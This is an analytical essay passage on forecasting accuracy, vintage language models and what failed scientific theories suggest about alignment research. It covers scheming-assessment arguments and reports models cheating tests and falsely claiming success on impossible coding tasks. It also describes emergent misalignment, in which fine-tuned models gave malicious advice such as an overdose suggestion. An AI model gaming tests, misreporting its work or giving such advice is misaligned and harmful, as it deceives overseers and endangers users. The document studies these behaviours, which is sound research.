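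Dreber and colleagues also used their market prices to estimate how probable each psychological hypothesis had been before anyone tested it, and got a median of about 9%. Both sides of the realism debate lack a base rate of this kind. The estimate covers only one kind of hypothesis in one field, and it relies on the traders' opinions. Since the traders overestimated how many studies would replicate, the true figure may be lower.

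### Forecasting new experiments

A replication is easier to forecast than a new experiment because the forecaster has already seen one result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of new results with 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology papers. The papers all appeared after March 2025, so that the language models being tested would not have learned the answers in training. Each question described an experiment and what the researchers measured. The forecaster then chose from a list of possible results, described the result in words, or gave a number that had to fall within a range.

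The human forecasters worked in the subfields they answered questions about, and 75% of them had doctorates. They were right about 20% of the time. The 15 language models, which had no access to the web, scored between 14% and 26%. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options made up 40% of the set, so someone who guessed on those and missed everything else would score roughly 10% to 13%, which is not far below the experts' 20%.

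The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Before they learned the answer, they rated from one to five how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. Since their average accuracy was 20%, they can have given the highest rating to at most about a fifth of the questions. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, but they did better on the questions that the experts considered predictable.

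This evidence about experts' confidence is encouraging but limited. Sehwag and colleagues wanted questions hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, so the 20% figure doesn't show how often scientists predict ordinary experiments correctly. The models were mostly from 2025, and newer ones might do better. More importantly, experts did best on outcomes they thought followed from established principles, which have already passed many tests. Good calibration about what an established theory implies doesn't show that experts are calibrated about whether an untested theory is true.

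### The next result and the fate of a theory

All of these studies measure how well people predict the next result, and a person can do this well with a false theory. A physicist who believed in Fresnel's aether could have correctly predicted the speed of light in moving water, and could have predicted that filling a telescope with water would not change the tilt needed to view a star. Before 1887 his predictions would have looked excellent. A scientist can also predict an experiment's result wrongly while being right about the theory, because experiments fail for many reasons unrelated to it.

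It is also easier to learn from forecasting replications than from judging theories. A replication market settles within a year or two, and the same person can trade on dozens of studies and find out where they went wrong. A scientist may commit to only a few theories in a career and not live to see what happens to them. It can also be hard to agree on the result. Fresnel's equations survived and his aether did not, so a bet made in 1850 that his theory was true would have been hard to settle.

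A forecast about a decisive test avoids much of this difficulty, because the test has a date and a result that nearly everyone accepts. Physicists have occasionally recorded such forecasts. In 2000 a group of them signed a bet in Copenhagen on whether experimenters would find the particles predicted by supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the standard theory of particle physics. They settled it in 2016, and those who had expected the particles lost. One bet among people who chose to bet can't provide an error rate, but a few hundred would be more useful than any list of famous errors. A later section covers studies of forecasts about AI experiments, which have begun to appear.

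### Language models that stop at a past date

Nobody can now ask a physicist of 1880 how probable a theory seemed, but a vintage language model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, might be a partial substitute. A language model learns to predict how a passage of text continues, so what it can produce depends on the text it learned from. If that text stops in 1900, the model should contain no information about what happened afterwards.

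Telling an ordinary model to answer as if it were 1900 does not reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*). The model is like Fischhoff's students, who had read the outcome and could not set it aside when he asked them to.

Several groups have trained vintage models from scratch. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, the largest one with published tests, on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text stops just before the First World War. The developer Michael Hla made two smaller models, GPT-1900 and GPT-1905. The training text for GPT-1900 stops before quantum theory and relativity, while the text for GPT-1905 covers Max Planck's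 early work on quantum theory but stops just before Einstein's special relativity. In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Date of the text | Amount of text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 22 billion tokens | 3.3 billion |
| GPT-1905 | Before 1905 | About 40 billion tokens | 3.3 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.2 billion |
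| talkie | Before 1931 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |

One test is whether later events surprise the model. If a model gives a passage of *n* bytes (roughly, *n* letters) the probability *P*, its surprise is

−log₂(*P*) / *n*,

measured in bits per byte. Levine and colleagues calculated this for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in several vintage models with events from Wikipedia's timelines, while a modern model's surprise stayed flat.

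The models can also answer questions about the future. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie answered no when asked whether a second world war was coming, on the grounds that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The answer also listed places where a war might start, including China and Japan. A historian could find both opinions in the newspapers of 1930, and a single answer does not show how much probability the model assigns to either.

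Vintage models are much weaker than modern ones at most other tasks. Luo and colleagues asked them about events from before their cutoff dates, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the year and some accurate detail. The chat version of talkie answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and the best version of TypewriterLM answered 6.2% correctly. On the easier part of a school science test, where guessing would score about 25%, talkie scored 56% and TypewriterLM 43%, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 77%. Some of the gap comes from the tests' modern wording and subjects. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in the style of an earlier century, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and the modern models' scores fell.

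*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, shows the same contrast. Among the models compared by which answers they made most probable, talkie did best. But on knowledge questions, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. A modern model, Kimi K3, also beat talkie on the benchmark's measure of fidelity to a date, by 94.8 to 87.7. A model can therefore write convincingly in the style of a period even if it has learned what happened next.

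### Physics problems for a model from 1900

Hla's experiments come closest to the history of failed theories. He trained GPT-1900 further on old physics texts, then presented it with observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, these included radioactive decay and two phenomena that physicists later explained with quantum theory: the light that hot bodies emit and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more high-scoring answers, to train it to reason about why the old physics failed. This version's physics score was 0.58, and a later version scored higher. The card doesn't define the scale, so it is hard to tell how good 0.58 is.

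Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about what physicists in 1900 could have seen. Hla chose observations that were known to have later overthrown the old physics, which is selection on the outcome. The training then rewarded the model for treating them as fatal to the old physics. Physicists in 1900 had no such guidance, just as the *Challenger* engineers did not know which of their many warning signs mattered. A fairer test would mix the famous anomalies with others from the same years that later proved harmless, and give the model no hint about which ones were harmless.

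Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model can get beyond its text. They showed vintage models example programs in Python, a computer language that appeared about 60 years after talkie's cutoff, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For example, talkie reversed a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did better, though progress was slow.

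### Leaks, bad scans and missing books

A vintage model is free of hindsight only if its training text contains nothing written after the cutoff date. Old books often contain newer writing, such as a preface added to a later edition, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text for anachronisms, but the model still picked up some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The catalogue had dated every volume by the journal's first year.

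In Luo and colleagues' test, vintage models gave fully correct answers about at most 0.1% of the events after their cutoffs, partly because they recall so little of anything. The version of TypewriterLM that leaked most was right about only 6.2% of the events it should have known, so its leak was about one-sixtieth of its normal recall. Failed theories may be more exposed than ordinary events, because publishers reprint physics papers that became important, often with notes that explain what happened next. The base model in Hla's main series also included some text from after 1900, according to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a version he rebuilt without it.

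Training a chat model can introduce hindsight too. Levine and colleagues used ratings from a modern model, Claude, to teach talkie to hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues were stricter, training TypewriterLM with example answers that came from old texts and contained only words from the source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

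Old text also has to be scanned from paper, and the software that converts the scans into text makes many mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

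These problems add to the shortage of old text. Levine and colleagues thought they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Later cutoffs make the work easier. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models on text up to each year from 1999 to 2024, and none of them could name a president elected after its cutoff. The models were still weak, and a modern model of similar size was trained on about 31 times as much text. Models like these could help judge recent findings, such as the psychology studies that later failed to replicate.

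The surviving text is also a selected record. About 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from a single library, Harvard's, and only 0.13% comes from Royal Society papers. The text is in English, but Lorentz set out his 1895 theory in German, and Einstein published in German too. An English model would therefore have learned about the aether largely from textbooks, encyclopaedias and magazines, where it probably looked more certain than it did to the people working on it. Yakura and colleagues note more generally that archives reflect what people chose to write down and keep, and that talking to a vintage model does not establish what people in the past believed.

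### Asking a model to rate an old theory

A researcher could use a vintage model to test the argument from famous errors. The researcher would draw theories at random from the journals and handbooks of 1900, so that the sample included those that held up. The model would receive the main evidence for each theory and its rivals, and assign a probability to each. The researcher would repeat this with different wordings and orders, because small changes in a question can alter a model's answer, and then compare the probabilities with what later happened to the theories. Using models with different cutoffs could show how much a particular result changed the probabilities. For example, the cutoffs of GPT-1900 and GPT-1905 fall on either side of 1904, when Lorentz published the final version of his theory.

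Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two statements, such as "light is a wave in the aether" and "light needs no medium", would be simpler but would mostly measure how people wrote. For two statements of 60 letters, a difference of only 0.1 bits per byte makes one 64 times as probable as the other, and an unusual choice of words could easily cause a difference of that size.

A model trained on the books of 1880 would probably rate the aether highly because their authors did. Its rating would summarize expert opinion, so it could help measure how confident experts were but could not show whether the evidence justified their confidence. To find that out, researchers would need a model able to weigh the evidence independently, and they would have to remove the experts' verdicts from its training text, or at least from the question.

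A vintage model might also help modern readers set aside what they know. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to interact with either talkie or a modern model, mainly by predicting the model's moral judgements. Those who used talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. The two models differ in much more than their training cutoff dates, so the experiment can't show that talkie's lack of information about later events caused the change. Nobody has tried the experiment with opinions about old scientific theories.

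No published study appears to have asked a vintage model to rate a set of old theories against their rivals and then checked the ratings against what happened. Levine and colleagues mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Rating an existing theory should be easier than inventing one. But the best vintage model with published scores still gets 44% of the easier school science questions wrong, so its rating of a theory such as the aether would not yet be very reliable.

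## What failed theories are said to show about alignment research

Even without measurements of this kind, writers on AI alignment already cite old theories as evidence about their own field, but they disagree about the lessons. Some warn that alignment researchers will accept false theories, as nineteenth-century physicists did, while others worry that these researchers will dismiss true ones.

### An argument about safety assessments

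Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, use history to criticise a plan in which AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research. Each generation of agents would help produce an overall safety assessment of the next, estimating the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every agent were trying to help.

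Their argument depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is a fuzzy task too, because nobody can say exactly what makes something look like a bus, but people do it well. Deciding how far an experiment on a weak model applies to a much stronger one is also fuzzy, and people may do it badly without noticing. The argument has five steps:

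1. Many research tasks are fuzzy, and people judge some of them unreliably.
2. Science has progressed anyway, because scientists kept testing their ideas and the tests exposed many errors.
3. This works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well where they are hard to test, as in psychology.
4. In alignment, the worst errors might come to light only when someone deploys a misaligned system, which could be catastrophic.
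5. So researchers cannot rely on repeated testing to correct errors of judgement, and AI agents have to do the fuzzy tasks reliably the first time.

Only steps 1 and 2 rest on historical cases. For step 3, Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein and the project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Kahneman and Klein concluded that experts' intuitions can be trusted when the experts work in a regular environment and have had a chance to learn from it. Step 4 is a claim about AI, and the history of science has little bearing on it.

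Bowkis and colleagues also report errors by current AI models. When Claude Opus 4.7 faced impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but not that it fools human reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change, partly because of how developers train the agents. If reviewers reward work that looks right, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. This resembles survivorship bias, so a reviewer who finds few errors learns little about how many remain.

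### Checking the aether example

For step 1, Bowkis and colleagues say that human judgement in science "has been consistently unreliable" and give the aether as their example. They write that physicists widely accepted it "despite the lack of supporting evidence" until the 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to abandon it.

The historical record does not support this account. Physicists had evidence from the bright spot in the disc's shadow, Fizeau's measurement in moving water and Maxwell's calculation of the speed of light. The 1887 result did not make them give up the aether either, since Lorentz developed his main aether theory after it.

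A more charitable reading is that all this evidence concerned light, and no experiment ever detected the ether itself. This is a fair criticism of the reasoning of the ether's proponents, but nobody had a developed theory of light without a medium to compare with theirs.

The aether is therefore a better example of reasonable judgement reaching a false conclusion than of flawed judgement. A safety assessment that is wrong through bad luck is as dangerous as one that is wrong through carelessness, but the remedy differs. More careful reviewers would probably not have rejected the aether in 1880, whereas a worked-out rival theory might have changed their minds. The case also complicates step 2, because experiments did not correct the error until physicists also had Einstein's theory.

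The aether illustrates another of Bowkis and colleagues' worries better. They imagine ten papers that each indicate that a model is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose each favourable result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. Ten independent results would multiply the odds that the model is safe by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case an unsafe model would produce favourable results as often as a safe one. The ten results together then multiply the odds by only

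1 / (0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 10.

The optical evidence for the aether had the same weakness. Fizeau's and Airy's results agreed with each other and with Fresnel's formula, but Laue's derivation of the formula from relativity implies that they would have been the same if light needed no medium. A physicist who counted them as separate confirmations of the medium would have been far too confident.

Step 1 is also stronger than the argument needs. Suppose a safety assessment puts the risk from a model at 0.1%, one assessment in 20 rests on a false theory, and the risk is 10% when it does. The overall risk is then about 0.6%, six times the stated figure. If only one assessment in 10,000 rested on a false theory, the stated figure would be almost right. The argument therefore works even if experts are wrong only occasionally, but a list of famous errors cannot show that they are wrong even that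 often.

### Experiments, proofs and arguments

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* compares whole fields, rather than single cases, by how people evaluate work in them. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a language model's accuracy in predicting text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people judge experiments and their interpretation. He includes mathematics in this category because its methods of checking are strong. The rest is conceptual research.

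He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science, with clear progress and wide agreement among experts. He attributes this to experiments and formal proof, and observes that sciences seem to do worse when these are scarce. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle debates about theories that make no testable predictions. He sees persistent disagreement and a much weaker record in philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

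Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science. In one of his examples, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists, because they can look inside a model and repeat an experiment quickly. But he classes some important work as conceptual, including the early case for worrying about alignment, proposals for supervising AI systems by having them debate, and attempts to define agency formally.

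His comparison of track records is an impression, not a count. Persistent disagreement is still useful evidence, because it doesn't depend on hindsight. If philosophers split evenly between several incompatible answers, most of those philosophers are wrong, just as at most one of the three accounts of light that Stanford compared can be true. Disagreement is a different problem from the one failed theories illustrate, because a community has to accept a theory before it can abandon it, and a field whose members agree on little has few accepted theories to fail.

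Philosophy's record may also look worse than it is because of selection. When people find a reliable way to settle a question, it tends to leave philosophy, as questions about motion became part of physics and questions about perception became part of psychology. The questions that remain are the ones nobody has settled. Alignment may be similar, since Carlsmith says that some early conceptual claims about deceptive AI have become testable as models improved. But people may need answers about alignment before they can test the relevant claims.

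Readers commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. One commenter had found conflicting figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a signalling chemical after releasing it. Repeating the experiments would have reproduced both figures. The commenter believed that one team had made a false assumption about what it was measuring, and that only someone thinking about the concepts would notice. Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by how people can check it, and that experiments could probably check this explanation once someone had proposed it.

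The commenter still objected that scientists can usually check an idea that an AI system says is missing from a paper, but nobody can check its report that nothing important is missing. This is a practical form of Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives. Carlsmith answered that other fields face much the same difficulty, which is true but does not make it easier for alignment.

Another commenter in the thread suggested that errors last longer in fields such as philosophy, where people who see the truth early can't win over the others by collecting more evidence, as scientists can. People with bad ideas can then rise in the profession and hire others who share them. Psychoanalysis seems to fit this account, since its institutes trained each new generation of analysts.

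### Whether alignment is so unusual

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, a forum post about automating research, takes a more relaxed view. It accepts that nobody can safely check whether a technique will work on a superintelligent system, but argues that every other judgement about alignment research, such as whether a paper is technically correct or useful to other researchers, is no harder than in other fields.

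Researchers in other sciences also wait a long time to learn whether their work was worthwhile. Nobody training an AI to do research could wait to find out whether each of its ideas cured Alzheimer's disease. Neuroscientists complain that they have plenty of data and too little theory, and pure mathematicians have no practical goal to measure their work against. The post also mentions two products of applied research that did great harm, leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer.

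This is a good reason not to apply the lesson of the aether to all alignment research, since most of it is ordinary technical work. But the argument from famous errors concerns the one judgement that the post makes an exception for. The post's examples also mostly involve delay, whereas Bowkis and colleagues are worried about danger. When an Alzheimer's drug fails, other researchers can try again, and governments restricted leaded petrol and the refrigerants after the harm became clear. Alignment will resemble these fields, and iteration may work, if the failures of advanced AI are gradual and recoverable, but not if an early failure is irreversible. Past scientific theories don't help us decide which is more likely.

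### Phlogiston and rejected pioneers

*Science-informed normativity* (2022), a blog post about how values should change as people come to understand the world better, describes how people replace some old concepts and keep others as approximations. They once explained fire and disease by spirits and curses, then by phlogiston and miasmas, and now by oxidation and bacteria, but they still use absolute space and time as approximations. Either could happen to the concepts that alignment researchers use, such as an AI system's "goal", and the history gives no way to tell which. Theories built on "goal" will need replacing if it turns out to be like phlogiston, but will work within limits if it is like absolute time.

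Contributors to alignment forums have also compared the field with alchemy. Alchemists shared a goal that would have transformed human life if achieved, but they were confused about their methods. On this view, alignment researchers may need their own phlogiston, a mistaken theory that helps them reach a better one. This reading of phlogiston is more favorable than Yudkowsky's and closer to Chang's.

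Comparing alignment research to alchemy is attractive partly because alchemy gave way to chemistry. Astrologers also shared an aim and lacked sound methods, but no science of horoscopes followed, so early confusion does not show that a field will mature. Chemists moved from phlogiston to oxygen by repeatedly weighing and heating substances, at little risk to anyone but themselves. The comparison is encouraging only if alignment researchers can also make repeated mistakes at little risk to others.

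*Science advances one funeral at a time*, another forum post, draws the opposite lesson to Bowkis and colleagues. It lists people whose ideas were rejected or ridiculed, including Wegener, McClintock, Marshall, Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Dan Shechtman, who discovered quasicrystals. It infers that the most important alignment ideas will come from people who question what everyone else takes for granted, and it invites readers with unconventional ideas to get in touch.

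Several commenters objected. One pointed out that for every such story there are several exciting claims that experts rightly dismissed, such as faster-than-light neutrinos. Another noted that Wegener's theory was not plate tectonics, and that geologists had been right about the flaws in his mechanism. A third said that the evidence persuaded many scientists to accept McClintock's and Marshall's findings within the two researchers' lifetimes.

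The two lessons seem to call for opposite policies, because a field that is stricter about new theories will accept fewer false ones but reject more true ones. But it doesn't have to use the same standard for every decision. A funder can support many odd ideas, since most failures waste only time and money. A developer who relies on a theory to declare a system safe needs much stronger evidence. The stories of rejected pioneers are a reason to fund odd ideas, but they don't justify lowering the developer's standard of evidence.

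### A reference class for a theory of ideal agents

How much a past error matters for alignment depends on which past theories one compares with the present ones. The difficulty is easiest to see with a particular theory. Some researchers use the mathematics of ideal agents to reason about how very capable AI systems will behave. Its best-known result is a theorem from the 1940s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it requires the agent's preferences to meet four conditions:

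- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

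The theorem states that such an agent chooses as if it had given each outcome *o* a number *u*(*o*), its utility, and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility, Σ *p*(*o*)*u*(*o*). The theory's application to AI includes the further claim that developers who make systems more capable will also push them towards meeting the four conditions. The theorem has been proved, but nobody can yet decisively test the claim about future AI systems. The theory is appealing partly because so much follows from four simple conditions.

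Alignment researchers have argued for years about how much to expect from such theories. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in 2018 for the mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness. Momentum has an exact formula that applies to any object. Biologists find fitness useful, but they cannot write a formula for a particular organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Choosing between these comparisons means choosing a reference class, physics or biology. The page adds that people also disagree about what the debate is about.

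Physicists have often admired theories before they could test them. Dirac's equation for the electron led him to predict a particle that nobody had knowingly observed, and experimenters found it in 1932. In 1974 physicists proposed an elegant theory that united three of nature's forces and implied that protons decay, but detectors in the 1980s did not find decay at the predicted rate. Michelson was tempted to say that the idea that everything is motion in the aether "ought to be true even if it is not". These cases suggest that elegance is a good reason to test a theory, but nobody has counted how often elegant theories pass their tests.

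Ideal-agent theory fits this class only loosely. A new theory in physics has to agree with a large body of earlier measurements before anyone takes it seriously, but ideal-agent theory has no comparable record with AI, and its record with people is poor. Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s that people's choices often violate the independence condition.

Clinical medicine would suggest much more pessimism. Drugs enter human trials with a plausible mechanism and encouraging results in cells or animals, but roughly nine in ten are never approved, some of them for commercial reasons. The step from animals to patients resembles the step from weak models to strong ones, so drug trials are a good reference class for a training method derived from the theory. They are a worse one for the theory itself, because they test interventions rather than general descriptions.

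Philosophy is a close reference class for ideal-agent theory, because people mostly judge the theory by argument. Part of the theory is itself a philosophical dispute. Since 1969 philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would leave the second box, and nothing otherwise. Some versions of the theory recommend taking both boxes and others only the closed one. If philosophy is the right reference class, experts' confidence is weak evidence and the dispute may never end. But there will eventually be a fact about how advanced AI systems behave, whereas philosophers may never get a result that settles Newcomb's problem.

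Mathematics supports the most confidence, because mathematicians rarely have to withdraw an accepted theorem, although Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem clearly belongs in this class, but the claim about AI hardly does. Euclid's geometry is a similar case. Its theorems still hold, and for some two thousand years nearly everyone thought they described physical space exactly. According to general relativity, they describe it only approximately.

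The same theory therefore looks almost certain or very doubtful depending on which class we compare it with. Much of the conflict disappears if we treat the theory as several claims and find a comparison for each.

| Claim | Closest reference class | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that meets the four conditions maximises expected utility | Mathematics | A gap in the proof |
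| More capable AI systems come closer to meeting the conditions | Physics before a decisive test, or biology | Capable systems whose choices stay inconsistent |
| Systems that meet them will resist correction | Philosophy and futurism | A coherent agent design that accepts correction |
| A method based on the theory makes such systems safe | Clinical medicine | Failure on stronger systems after success on weak ones |

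Someone who gives the theorem 99.9%, and each later claim 60% if the ones above it are true, should give all of them together about 22%. The theory's elegance mainly supports the theorem, so letting it raise confidence in the other claims is a mistake. Carlsmith's method of sorting research by how people can check it is a reasonable way to choose the classes, because it does not require knowing how the theory turned out, but it provides no number for any class.

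### How errors lasted and what might catch them

A single failed theory is enough to show that anyone writing a safety assessment should allow for the theory behind it being wrong. Failed theories are more useful for showing how errors can persist. Physicists kept the aether partly because they had no developed alternative. Some chemists protected phlogiston by changing what the word meant. Doctors trusted hormone therapy because of non-randomised studies.

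Each of these has a plausible counterpart in alignment. Funders can pay people to develop rivals to the favoured theory. Researchers can decide what would count as "scheming" before they see the results, and test a safety method against a fair comparison. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends similar practices, including preregistration and organised scepticism. It builds on essays by Nora Ammann, who has asked which comparisons with other sciences help alignment researchers and which mislead them.

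Past cases cannot show how much such safeguards would reduce errors, because many theories that held up also lacked them. Researchers could measure this by testing reviewers on errors whose location the researchers already know. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether people who miss them at first can find them with an AI system's help. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger test in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team searches for them.

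Either exercise would measure the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. That share would probably be higher than the share of real errors they would catch, since someone has to think of an error in order to plant it. Nobody could have tested the physicists of 1880 by planting the assumption that light needs a medium, because the people running the test would have believed it too.

No number of failed theories will settle whether ideal-agent theory is right. A critic would do better to look for capable AI systems that keep violating the four conditions without losing anything. A supporter could help by listing in advance the observations that would change their mind.

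## Direct tests of alignment researchers' judgement

A critic could test alignment researchers directly, instead of arguing from the aether, by asking them what they expect and checking whether they were right. Hardly anyone has done this for their theories. The nearest evidence comes from a survey about one surprising experiment and two contests over which methods would work best. All three concern experiments rather than theories, as did the replication markets and SciPredict.

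### A result that researchers did not expect

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example a user asked for ordinary code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The trained model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It told a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills, and it chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. The team called this effect emergent misalignment. It almost disappeared when the training code was secure, and mostly disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class.

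Evans, who directs the non-profit Truthful AI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan (2025) that the team found the result by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. At first he suspected that the training had simply broken the model.

Before publishing their paper on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans's team surveyed researchers, who read a long list of possible experimental results and rated how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones. According to the team's announcement of the paper in February 2025, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility towards people. In the summer of 2026, Evans told Zershaaneh Qureshi, in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that his team had asked people to predict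 the result without telling them it was real, and that people had not expected it.

These count as foresight judgements because the respondents did not know which results had happened. The list also kept them from guessing which result the team cared about. But Evans called the exercise a "little survey", and the accounts of it give only an overall verdict, not the number of respondents or the spread of their ratings. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about a follow-up study, calls the respondents experts, while Evans said only "people". They rated surprise, not probability, so nobody can check their calibration.

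The survey also selected on the outcome, because the team asked about a result that had already surprised them. A single result chosen this way cannot show how often researchers' expectations fail, but a survey of every experiment the team ran in a year could.

The survey may even have made the researchers' task too easy, because someone had already thought of the result and put it on the list. Filan told Evans that he would not have thought to test for it, and Evans knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted it. In a supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version published in *Nature*, the team writes that to its knowledge nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. This is a small-scale example of Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives.

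### Readers who found it predictable

In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, one referee finds the spread from insecure code to hatred of humanity "very surprising". Another at first called it "an unexpected generalisation effect". After the team replied, the same referee wrote in a second report that "it isn't surprising that a narrow dataset can unlearn refusal", and now thought that earlier findings readily explained the effect, above all a 2024 paper that had traced models' refusals of harmful requests to a single pattern in their internal activity.

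That paper was already available when the referee wrote the first report, which mentioned the line of research but as something the team should look into. This looks a lot like hindsight bias, and it resembles Wong's study, in which people found a result more obvious once they had an explanation for it. It is not proof, because the referee was also arguing against publication and had read several months of follow-up work, which are both reasons to set a higher bar for novelty.

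The explanation also fits the result only loosely. A model that has lost its refusals should help people who ask for something harmful, but the insecure-code model volunteered malicious answers to harmless questions. The team replied that models they had trained only to comply with harmful requests behaved very differently.

Some alignment researchers make the milder claim that they had long expected training to generalise in ways nobody intended. That may well be true, but the expectation fits almost any strange result and would not have helped them pick the real one from the survey's list. To measure hindsight bias, the team could have shown the same list, with the true result marked, to other researchers, as Slovic and Fischhoff did with their descriptions of experiments.

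### How strong the effect is

How surprising the result should be also depends on its size, which is disputed. The team asked each model questions many times, had another model score the answers, and counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) attributes the difference to selection effects.

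| Model and training | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code | Eight selected | 20% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 48 fixed in advance | 6% |
| Qwen-Coder-32B, insecure code | Eight selected | 6% |
| Qwen 32B, harmful advice on medicine, finance or sport | Eight selected | 18% to 39% |
| Another model, unusual aesthetic preferences | Eight selected | 5.9% |
| Another model, scatological preferences | Eight selected | 4.5% |

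The last two rows come from *Position* (2026), which describes training on non-malicious data. They suggest that almost any odd training produces a few bad answers, so a rate of 5% or 6% is weak evidence that a model has learned malice. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* made a similar point about the original experiment. On the questions fixed in advance, the insecure-code model's rate was 5.7%, hardly different from the 5.2% of a model trained only to comply with harmful requests.

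Other results favour the team. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on insecure code, according to the team's reply to the referees. The harmful-advice models in the table almost always answered coherently, whereas a third of Qwen-Coder's answers were incoherent. The commenter objected that bad medical advice is much closer to the test questions than code is, so a model has less far to generalise. The researchers who wrote the post replied that bad advice about vitamins is still a long way from murdering a husband.

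The team also argued that the exact rate matters little, because a model that tells users to kill themselves even a few per cent of the time is a serious problem. That is right for safety, but the rate matters more for the survey, because researchers who found the worst answers surprising were not judging how often they occurred. Someone could have correctly expected a rate near 5% and still have been astonished by the examples.

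### Predicting which method will win

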